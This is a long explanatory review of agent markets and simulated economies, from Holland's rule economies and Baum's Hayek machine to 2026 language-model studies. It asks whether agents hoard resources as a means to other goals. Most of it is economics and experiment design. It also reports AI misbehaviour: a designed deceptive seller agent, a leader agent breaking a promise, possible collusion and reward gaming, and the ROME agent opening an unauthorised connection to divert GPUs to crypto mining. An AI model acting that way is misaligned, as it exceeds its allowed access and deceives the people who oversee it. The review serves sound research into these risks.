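| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
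| 10 | 107 | 126 | 165 |
| 50 | 189 | 197 | 199 |

After one run, only the third rule is richer. It then bids more, which enriches the second rule, which then bids more and enriches the first. Each balance levels off at 200, where a rule pays out 20 credits a run and takes in 20. If the rules bid a twentieth of their balances instead, each balance would level off at 400, but the rules would do the same work.

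Kwee and colleagues point out that Holland's system does not conserve money, which may cause inflation. New rules are one source of the problem, because the system gives each one fresh money. Suppose an old rule leads the program into a dead end where only new rules bid. Each new rule pays the old rule until its own money runs out, and the system then supplies another, so the old rule grows rich even though the program never receives a reward.

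In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design in which the total amount of credit could change only through outside reward and through what agents consumed. Kwee and colleagues note that agents in this design could still steal money from one another and use it in ways that did not help the system.

### Property in the Hayek machine

Eric Baum's Hayek machine, developed in the late 1990s, combined conserved money with enforced property. One agent at a time owns the right to act. It must sell this right to the highest bidder, which pays the owner, takes an action, collects any reward and then sells the right in turn. An agent's profit from a turn is therefore

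reward + next winner's bid − its own bid.

Kwee and colleagues report a run of their own version in which agents move blocks to copy a coloured stack and earn 100 credits for finishing. An agent that bids 7.78 makes the first three moves, two agents that each bid 8.07 share the next seven, and one that bids 35.80 makes the last. Each winner pays its bid to the previous winner, so an agent that wins several turns in a row pays itself. The first agent gains 0.29, the pair together gain 27.73, and the last agent gains 64.20. The profits total 92.22, the reward minus the first payment.

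Agents cannot create money by trading among themselves, because the payments between them cancel out. An agent that spoils the stack bears the cost, because the next bidder will pay less for the stack. Baum reports in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that the market price comes to estimate the future reward from using an agent, and that new agents can enter only if they are better than their direct competitors.

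The Hayek machine also changes who pays for newcomers. In the version that Kwee and colleagues rebuilt, an agent with more than 1,000 credits could create a child with a copied, mutated or random rule. The parent supplied the child's starting money from its own balance and received a share of the child's later profits, so parents would lose money on children that failed. All agents also paid a tax in proportion to the computing time they used, and the system deleted agents that had been inactive for about 100 tasks. Earlier versions charged a fixed tax and deleted agents that ran out of money.

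Baum considered such rules essential. In his 1998 manifesto, quoted in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), he argued that rational agents will collaborate only if someone imposes an appropriate structure, and he offered a result analogous to the first welfare theorem.

There is less evidence on what agents do when these rules are missing. Kwee and colleagues describe the loopholes as weaknesses of the older designs, but report no experiment in which agents exploited them. The nearest result is Baum's finding, cited in *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), that bids that adapt over time can produce inflationary speculative bubbles. In a bubble, an agent pays a high price because it can resell at a higher one, even though no reward justifies either price.

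In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) started the Hayek machine with programs made of random code. At its best, the economy that evolved solved almost all random block-stacking problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed at most 8.

Kwee and colleagues found the system hard to reproduce. Their version typically reached stacks of five blocks and stopped improving. When they gave it Baum and Durdanovic's five-rule solution, it reached stacks of 30 within 1,000 tasks. Allowing agents to create new agents slowed it down, probably because each new agent automatically outbid those that already had the solution.

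### Equal bids and unequal balances

Kwee and colleagues also published the agents' balances from a small maze experiment. The program starts on the left or the right and has to find food. Two places in the maze look identical but require opposite moves, so the program must store one bit to remember which side it started on. Reaching the food earns 100 credits. The number of agents first grew to 1,000 or more, but only eight remained after the system had learned the maze.

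All eight agents bid 100, but their balances ranged from about 104 to 951 credits. The balances add up to about 2,300, so the richest agent held about 41% of the wealth.

The richest agent was not the most useful. It acts only in runs that start on the left, whereas the poorest agent takes the last step to the food in every run. With all bids at 100, an agent pays 100 credits for its turn and gets 100 back, so no agent profits from acting. The agents' balances presumably come from profits in earlier runs, before competition pushed bids up to the full reward.

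Wealth is concentrated here, but the richest agent could do little with its money. It would lose money by bidding above 100, and it had just under the 1,000 credits it needed to have a child. The poorest agent could still afford its turn.

### A market of language models

Qi and colleagues replaced the simple rules with language models. All agents in their system, Economy of Minds, run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has one prompt that tells it when to volunteer and another that tells it what to do if it wins. The volunteer with the highest bid acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner pays the system, and the last one collects the reward for the task.

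The system sets agents' bids for them. When a new agent first volunteers, the system permanently fixes its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees the agent at least one turn. The agent grows richer if its actions are worth more than its bid, but loses money and eventually goes bankrupt if they are worth less.

Between tasks, agents pay rent, and the system deletes those that run out of money. It adds new agents by making slightly altered copies of the richest agent and by rewriting the prompts of failed or poor agents to correct their mistakes. In the strictest designs, new money enters only as reward, but this system also gives starting money to new agents.

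This could bring back the problem of old agents living off newcomers, but Economy of Minds has a partial safeguard. If an agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the system deletes it, restores the other agents' balances to their pre-task levels, and reruns the task, up to a limit. The survivors therefore lose what the bankrupt agent paid them in that task, although they keep what it paid in earlier ones.

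Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. They limited the agents, for example by giving each one a single tool or allowing only short answers. The table compares the trained markets with systems whose agents had no such limits. The figures in brackets are averages.

| Task | Market | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Maths with Llama 3.1, % correct | 57.0 (43.9) | Single agent: 51.9 |
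| Maths with Gemma 2, % correct | 45.1 | Single agent: 44.3 |
| Financial research, % correct | 60.0 | Single agent: 45.0 |
| Scientific research, % correct | 20.0 (8.5) | Self-improving agents: 5.0 (1.8) |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | Single agent: 43.1 |
| Data transfer, cost (lower is better) | 657 (673) | Single evolving coding agent: 930 |

Qi and colleagues describe the competing systems as stronger, but the single agents run on the same language models as the market. Their only advantage is having all the tools or more room to answer. The maths result for Llama also depends on using the best run, since the market's average of 43.9% is below the single agent's 51.9%.

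The market may also have used more computation. The researchers still plan to compare the approaches with equal computing budgets, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of them work. The societies tested so far had only 10 to 17 agents.

### What the auction contributes

To see which parts of the market matter, Qi and colleagues removed them one at a time in the financial research task.

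| System | Average % correct | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No altered copies of rich agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |
| Single agent | 45.0 | 45.0 |

Removing the auction lowered the average score by 4.5 points, less than the value of one question on a test of 20 questions worth 5 points each. Stopping either way of creating new agents lowered the score far more. In this task, most of the benefit came from changing the population over time rather than from the auction.

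The sizes of rewards and rent also mattered. In the maths task, cutting rewards to a fifth of their original size lowered the average from 43.9% to 39.0%. Quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9%, presumably because weak agents could then avoid bankruptcy. Raising the rent tenfold lowered the average to 41.8%.

### Who became rich

Qi and colleagues plot each agent's wealth over time for three of the 24 chip-design problems. Wealth became concentrated in agents that repeatedly helped set new records, while several newcomers went bankrupt. The paper does not measure inequality or hoarding for any task, and it does not report that any agent exploited the rules.

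The paper does report other signs of concentration. In the scientific research task, descendants of a single agent were largely responsible for nine of the eleven successful training runs. That agent's job was reasoning, which most of the questions required, so its descendants had more chances to earn than most other agents.

In another test, Qi and colleagues added an agent with all the tools to the financial research market to see if it would take over. Its descendants multiplied briefly, but only one agent of this type remained for the rest of training, while two types of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues explain that the generalist's prompt filled up with cautious advice for every situation, while each specialist's prompt came to give precise advice for one. Having more tools did not lead to a monopoly in this test, which covered only one task.

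The paper's theory suggests that profits shrink as a market settles. Assuming stable rewards and a steady supply of good newcomers, among other conditions, the highest surviving bid for a given situation approaches the value of the best available agent's action. An agent that pays nearly the full value of its turn makes almost no profit, as in the maze, so its balance stops growing and rent slowly reduces it.

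### When wealth stops tracking usefulness

How wealth affects later turns depends on the design. In Holland's system, richer rules bid more and so win more turns. In Economy of Minds, bids are frozen, so money buys no extra turns directly. John writes that successful agents gain more opportunities to act, but they gain them by surviving longer and having more descendants.

An agent's survival can depend heavily on its balance. Suppose a useful agent gains 10 credits in 60% of its turns and loses 10 in the rest. If it starts with 10 credits, it has a two-in-three chance of eventually going bankrupt, despite earning 2 credits a turn on average. If it starts with 100 credits, the chance is below 2%. A reserve would therefore help any agent that must survive to reach its goals.

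The same reserve protects agents that are no longer useful. If the tasks changed and rent were 1 credit per task, an idle agent with 951 credits would last for 951 tasks. If it were also the richest agent, the system would keep making copies of it. Deleting inactive agents regardless of their wealth, as Kwee and colleagues did, solves this problem.

The effect of rent also depends on whether it is fixed or proportional to wealth. A fixed rent takes the same amount from every agent, so it removes poor agents and hardly affects rich ones. A proportional rent limits large balances, much like the tax on savings in some markets for processor time.

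*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) suggests a proportional charge on the current owner to stop it from holding out against buyers. In the paper's basic algorithm, an agent can bid no more than its wealth, and an owner that wins again pays itself. A rich owner could therefore bid everything it had at every step and keep control at no net cost, even if a poorer agent would act better. With a charge of 1% a step, an owner with 951 credits would fall below 100 after about 225 steps, and a rival with 100 credits could then outbid it.

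Groups of agents can cause a similar problem. If two agents always trade with each other, the payments between them cancel out, so only payments to and from outsiders change their combined wealth. Qi and colleagues prove that bankruptcy eventually eliminates a colluding group if every part of it that could survive would lose money to outsiders. They acknowledge that a group that at least breaks even may persist and could form a monopoly. They did not test this with language models.

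All these designs also depend on the reward matching what the designer wants. An agent that raised its score in some other way would still grow rich, and the property rules would protect its earnings.

### Whether any agent treats wealth as a means

The agents in these markets mostly do not pursue wealth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe them as programs, not utility-maximisers. In Economy of Minds, an agent's decisions depend on its prompts and what it observes of the task, and it cannot change its bid or decide to save. It accumulates credits because its actions happen to be worth more than they cost. One way to test whether an agent pursues wealth or is only selected for gaining it is to announce that credits will soon expire, and this would not change the agent's behaviour.

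The closest example of resource management involved calls to a scoring tool rather than credits. In the data-transfer task, agents improved a program and had a limited budget of these calls. After one agent had wasted calls on changes that made no difference, a rewritten version of its prompt told it to run lightweight checks first and to request a score only if an improvement seemed likely. The new prompt encourages the agent to save calls for the sake of the task, but not to acquire more of them, and the evolved prompts printed in the paper do not mention credits.

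Other designs could give agents more reason to care about money. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite a 2020 proof by Michael Chang and colleagues that a market with second-price auctions acts optimally as a whole when its agents are in a Nash equilibrium. Each agent's final goal in such a market is profit, so seeking profit would not count as accumulating money as a means to a goal, but keeping a reserve to make later profits would.

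Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider market-based learning promising but underexplored. Their paper contains no experiments, and they say the most pressing need is for precise theoretical results on how well such markets work. They also acknowledge that trying large numbers of simple agents is less efficient than the usual way of training neural networks, which calculates how to adjust each part of the network.

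One proposal is a "wide" market, in which agents own and trade many separate goods instead of passing one right to act between them. Agents could then hold stocks of particular goods, as they can in a market for processors and memory. A wide market would be a better test of whether agents accumulate resources, but it is harder to build. Finding prices that balance supply and demand for many goods is often computationally intractable, and it is unclear how to assign property when agents can observe only part of the world.

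One of the Economy of Minds researchers told John that the next step is to let agents identify which market rules help or hinder them and propose new ones. People currently set the rent and the starting money. An agent that could influence those rules and understood how its balance affected its survival would, unlike the present agents, have a reason to seek wealth.

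## What language-model agents do in simulated economies

Economy of Minds fixed its agents' bids, and the agents in Harris and Suo's grid worlds had no money, so neither experiment could show an agent choosing to build up a reserve. In 2026, several research groups gave language models more freedom in simulated economies, where the models could work, trade, set prices, make gifts or run for office. Some of these agents ended up with far more than they used, but a large balance does not prove that an agent gathered resources as a means to some further goal.

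Suppose an agent whose job is to encode 100 videos finishes with 60 spare credits. This is good evidence that the agent was trying to accumulate credits if three conditions hold.

1. Nobody told the agent to gather credits or scored it on how many it had.
2. The agent still gathers credits when the experimenters give it a different final goal, such as answering searches.
3. The agent stops gathering credits when they no longer help, for instance because they no longer buy processor time.

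If the first condition fails, credits may be the agent's final goal. If the third fails, the agent may be following a habit or want credits for their own sake. If only the second fails, the agent could still be pursuing credits as a means to one particular goal, but its behaviour would not support the thesis that many different goals call for the same means.

### When the experimenters assign the goal

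Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself expensive. Their five agents ran on five small language models and paid energy for every token they produced, tokens being the fragments of words that such models generate. If S is a model's size, roughly its number of parameters in billions, T tokens cost

0.015 × T × √S.

An answer of 4,000 tokens therefore used 120 units of energy for a model of size 4 and 180 units for a model of size 9. An agent that ran out of energy shut down until another agent donated some. In each of 30 rounds, an agent could attempt one of 12 exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, donate energy, or do nothing. Agents that answered the same question correctly split the reward.

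The prompts told agents to stay active. They also told each agent to maximise its own energy in one condition and the group's total energy in the other. The table gives averages over five runs of each condition.

| Model | Earned per unit spent, own energy | Earned per unit spent, group energy | Donations as share of actions, group energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 1.39 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1.13 | 0.91 | 3% |
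| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.42 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0% |

Agents working for themselves made no donations in these runs. Agents working for the group gave almost all their donations to the two largest models, which shut down at least once in every run. The donations kept these two models active longer, but some donors ran out of energy as a result.

This was a poor way to maximise the group's energy, because the largest model earned back only 0.36 units for each unit it spent. A central controller with the same objective would have left that model switched off, but the agents gave it resources even though they had an explicit goal of accumulation.

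Hansen and colleagues then removed the surcharge for size, which made tokens cheaper for every model. No agent ran out of energy, and no agent donated in either condition. Agents seem to have donated in order to restart others, since donations stopped when no agent needed restarting.

In another variant, an agent could spend 10 units and its turn to make one question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, all while working for itself. The agents had little reason to obstruct each other, because a rival's energy did not reduce their own. They did behave selfishly in smaller ways. When agents recommended actions to one another before each round, those working for themselves more often advised several others to attempt the same question, which would split the reward.

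The study does not meet the first condition, because the prompts set energy as the goal. Changing the goal from individual to group energy does not meet the second condition, because both goals are about energy.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) also built gain into the goal by defining each firm's reward as its profit. Five firms, all run by the same language model, sold one product for up to 365 simulated days. Each firm started with $500, bought stock at $1 a unit and paid $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers arrived each day, each of whom compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm left the market for good when its cash fell below zero. The researchers ran the market three times with each model.

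| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

The Gemini and GPT firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Most failed, and the survivors then raised their prices. Sales became concentrated in a few firms, although all five Claude firms survived under the same rules.

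The rules also made saving expensive by taxing firms' cash at 5% a day. If five firms split 30 daily sales equally at $1.94, each makes $3.64 a day before the tax. The tax would then shrink each firm's balance from $500 towards about $73. A single surviving firm that sold 30 units a day at $3.42 could build up about $1,400. So a firm in this market can hold a large reserve only after its rivals have gone.

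The firms in the price war may have cut prices only to win the next sale, in which case the last survivor became a monopoly by accident. Or some may have accepted losses to drive out rivals and charge more later, which would mean they were pursuing a larger share of the market. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by replacing each bankrupt firm with a new one. Driving out rivals would then gain a firm nothing, so a firm that cut prices for that reason should stop.

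Karten and colleagues varied how many firms each customer compared. When customers saw all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if the prompts told all five to keep their prices above cost. When each customer saw only one firm, giving three of the five that instruction kept bankruptcies between 13% and 20%. The kind of accumulation that followed therefore depended on how many firms each customer saw as well as on the model.

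In the study's second market, which dealt with fraud, twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers. A single deceptive agent controlled some of the sellers, advertised poor cars as good ones, and replaced any seller identity whose reputation fell too low. Even when it controlled nine of the twelve sellers, it took only 10% to 17% of revenue, because buyers often declined to buy. The designers gave the agent this strategy, so its behaviour isn't evidence of whether agents would adopt it on their own.

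### An elected allocator

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, gave their agents no economic strategy. Six identical agents, running on GPT or DeepSeek models, each started with 38 units of energy. Each agent used 3 units a day to stay active and 0.08 for each call to the language model. Three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, were available each day, and solving them was the only source of new energy. Agents could send messages, transfer energy and vote for a leader. An agent whose energy reached zero was permanently removed, and each simulation lasted at most 25 days.

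In an earlier trial world without puzzles, agents sent 83 messages and held elections but never transferred energy to one another. The leader chose the size of a shared pack of resources eight times and picked the largest available seven times. This is the closest behaviour to expansion in the study, but if a larger pack had no drawback, an agent with almost any goal would have reason to choose it.

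Agents made 86 transfers across the 12 main worlds, which had puzzles, and none in the one world without puzzles. Zhang and Shang conclude that, without productive work, the ability to transfer energy was not enough to produce exchange. The comparison is weak because only one world lacked puzzles, and two of the 12 worlds with puzzles also had no transfers.

Most of the transfers were small, averaging about 1.6 units. In 34 cases the recipient could not otherwise have paid the next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients were still active after that charge. The agents also made loans. The researchers counted a transfer as a loan only if a message mentioned a debt and a payment came back within a day.

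The main comparison varied the elected leader's power. In half of the 12 worlds, the leader decided which agents could attempt the day's puzzles. In the other half, agents campaigned and voted in the same way, but the system assigned the puzzles at random. A leader with real power resembles a central controller, except that it also competed with the other agents and had not been given an objective for the group.

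Zhang and Shang measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. They averaged two coefficients, one for how often each agent had received a puzzle and one for energy. The table shows what changed when the leader controlled the puzzles.

| Measure | GPT | DeepSeek | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in access to puzzles | +0.015 | +0.025 | +0.020 |
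| Inequality in energy | +0.230 | +0.069 | +0.149 |
| Combined inequality | +0.122 | +0.047 | +0.085 |
| Days on which nobody received a puzzle | −3.3 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| Longest run of days an agent went without | −1.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |

Leaders with power gave themselves more of the puzzles, and energy became more concentrated. They also did the job better than the random system in two respects, leaving fewer days without any work assigned and excluding agents for shorter stretches. There are 400 possible ways to shuffle the labels on the worlds within each model family, and 10 of them would have produced a difference in combined inequality at least as large as the one observed. The result just meets the threshold the researchers had set in advance, which was exactly 10 in 400.

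The calculation for energy counts an inactive agent as having zero. If three of six agents have run out and the others hold equal amounts, the coefficient is 0.5, even if no survivor has built up a stock. Part of the increase may therefore reflect some agents running out before others.

The total supply of energy was also falling. An average world started with 228 units and produced about 79 more, and daily charges and model calls used up nearly all of this. The experiment therefore gives evidence that an allocator can concentrate resources. It cannot test the argument that a controller would enlarge its pool, because the leader could not order more puzzles or increase the energy they yielded.

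Some leaders won office by promising access. In one world, an agent offered another a puzzle in return for its support, won, and gave the day's puzzles to three others. It later admitted breaking its promise. Such cases were rare, with one clear breach among ten promises in the six worlds with a powerful leader. (A promise counted as broken only if the agent won, controlled the puzzles and withheld one although the other side had met every condition.)

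### When energy stopped mattering

Twelve more worlds come closer to meeting the three conditions. In four of them, Zhang and Shang deleted the instruction to survive but kept the energy costs. The agents behaved much as before, and transfers that kept another agent active rose slightly, from 12 to 14. The original instruction had not told agents to gather energy, and without it nothing told them to stay active either. This meets the first condition fairly well but the second only partly, because the researchers removed a goal without replacing it.

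In another four worlds, agents could still see, earn and transfer energy, but running out of it had no consequences. They made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the comparison worlds. They still competed for puzzles whose only reward was energy they didn't need, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of access.

The changes differed sharply between the two model families. The table gives the average change per world, from two worlds of each kind.

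| Measure | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of energy | −19.5 | −0.5 |
| Promises of access to puzzles | 0 | +13.5 |
| Votes exchanged for access | 0 | +1.5 |
| Longest run of days an agent went without a puzzle | +5.0 | +2.5 |

Two GPT worlds accounted for almost all of the fall in transfers, and two DeepSeek worlds accounted for all of the rise in promises. Some of the increases also occurred because the agents survived longer. Every symbolic world ran for the full 25 days with all six agents active, which left more time for elections and for an agent to go without a puzzle.

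The GPT agents treated energy as a means when they gave it away, since they stopped giving once a gift could no longer keep any agent active. But giving energy away is not accumulating it, and the study does not report whether agents tried to build up larger balances.

The third condition seems to fail for access to puzzles, because agents kept competing for it after the reward had stopped being useful. One explanation is that models trained to complete tasks value solving puzzles for its own sake, in which case a slot still helped them. An experiment could test this by having the leader hand out energy directly, without puzzles. If agents still campaigned for the symbolic energy, a liking for puzzles could not be the reason.

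### Windfalls in a simulated town

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) has the most direct measurement of saving. It simulates a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses. Agents could work shifts, buy food and pay one another, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The simulation tracked every rupee. Money entered through tourists and government grants and left only through a government account. Most of the 91 runs lasted two simulated weeks, four lasted 12 weeks, and one lasted 26.

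In one set of nine runs, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees after the first day. Almost two weeks later, they still had 96.7% of it. They had spent an average of 2,096 rupees on purchases since the grant, and the other agents had spent 1,896. The 200-rupee difference is 4% of the grant and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Regmi and colleagues note that human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

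The agents saved the money, but they may never have decided to. An agent that bought the same meals every day without looking at its balance would have produced the same result. The median agent in the ordinary runs had about 24,000 rupees, enough for more than five months of purchases at the rate above, so another 5,000 rupees would have changed little about what it could do.

Businesses also accumulated money passively. Regmi and colleagues compared runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many arrivals, and found that business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the runs with more tourists. About 50% more businesses made sales, and each took in roughly three times as much. Total wages hardly changed, so their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. The money stayed with businesses largely because agents did little to change that. Owners could have raised wages or prices, but in a typical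 run agents used the price-setting action only about 18 times out of some 28,000 actions.

Saving on this scale did not make the agents' wealth more concentrated. The rank correlation in the table compares the agents' wealth rankings at the start and the end, and would be 1 if no agent changed rank.

| Length of run | Number of runs | Rank correlation | Share held by richest tenth | Gini coefficient |
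|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 57.7% | 0.672 |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 54.1% | 0.654 |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 51.2% | 0.643 |

Wealth was very unequal from the start and became slightly less so. Many agents changed places in the wealth ranking over half a year, but a two-week experiment would have made the ranking look fixed. The last row depends on a single run, but every 12-week run showed more movement in the ranking than any two-week run.

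The town appears to satisfy the first condition, since the study gave agents no score they had to raise. The study did not test the second condition, because the agents' goals never changed, or the third, because money kept its value throughout. The researchers could test the third by announcing that all cash would soon expire.

Another result suggests that these agents did not plan very carefully. Invitations to talk failed about 97% of the time, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could join. The agents received thousands of error messages explaining the limit but kept sending invitations.

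### The ROME agent

A case outside these simulations has attracted more attention as evidence that agents seek resources. ROME is a language model that a team affiliated with Alibaba trained to carry out tasks by running code. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' paper, reports that security systems at Alibaba's cloud service detected suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack. The alerts recurred over several training runs, and the developers used training records to match the alerts to episodes in which the agent was running code.

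According to *Let It Flow*, the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. Neither action was part of its task instructions or necessary to complete the tasks. The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. They later added examples of safe behaviour to the training data.

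News reports made stronger claims about the case. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked it to safety researchers' warnings about convergent instrumental goals, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described an agent that had gone rogue and started a side business. Sceptics replied online that the developers had not explained what they meant by "instrumental" or how they knew what had caused the mining. Some suggested that an employee had done it, or that an outsider had planted instructions for the agent to find.

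The alerts matched the agent's actions, which makes it less likely that an employee acting separately caused them. It is harder to rule out that someone planted instructions for the agent, because this would leave the same pattern in the records. The developers' account doesn't include logs of what the agent wrote before it began mining, which would be the best available evidence of a motive.

Even if ROME acted without outside influence, the case meets only part of the first condition. Nobody asked it to mine, but it is unclear whether mining, or the habits of tool use that led to it, ever earned it a higher score in training. The developers do not report comparing different goals or testing whether mining stopped when it could not help. They also do not report that ROME spent or tried to spend any proceeds, as it might have if it was mining to fund its tasks. ROME had no prices to respond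 to and no other agents to bid against, so the case has little bearing on what would happen in a market.

### Small worlds, prompts and imitation

Lee, Bu and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that a real society of agents needs individual objectives, shared rules, independent decisions, and a large population that interacts over a long time. They say that no existing system has all four, and that economic simulations tend to be small and tightly constrained. Size matters for accumulation because each agent in a world of five or six can affect prices. One bankruptcy in *Agent Bazaar* removes a fifth of the sellers, but in a market with a thousand sellers it would hardly affect the price.

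The choice of model can matter more than the design of the agent around it. Regmi and colleagues replaced the town's usual model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b and kept the town, its population and the available actions the same. Median wealth fell by 23%, the Gini coefficient rose by 6%, and agents moved between wealth groups 62% more often. The researchers also had to change some technical settings, such as the output length limit, to make the new model work reliably, and these changes may explain part of the difference. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any economic outcome, but that comparison used only six pairs of runs. *Agent Bazaar* scored 20 models, but the other three studies covered far fewer. In the town, only agents running on Qwen received cash grants, so their low spending may not be typical of language models in general.

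The results may also depend on the prompts. Hansen and colleagues warn that different wording could change their agents' behaviour substantially. Regmi and colleagues suggest that simply reminding owners they can raise wages might get money circulating in the town again, but they did not test this. Training can change behaviour too. When Karten and colleagues trained a small model to keep its prices steady, the survival rate of the untrained firms competing with it rose from zero to 68%.

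Imitation is harder to rule out. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of elections, loans and savings accounts, so an agent could copy these arrangements without working out that they help. Zhang and Shang partly addressed this by replacing the political words in four worlds with neutral symbols, and the agents competed for the leader's position about as much as before. They may still have recognised an election from its structure, since they were choosing one member to hand out scarce work. However, the town's agents kept nearly all of a windfall, which is very different from what people do.

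A test with unfamiliar rules would give a clearer answer. Suppose an agent gets more processor time the fewer credits it holds, and can give credits away freely. Human writing contains few examples of this. An agent that gathers credits only as a means to processor time would give them away, while one that copies ordinary human habits would probably keep saving them.
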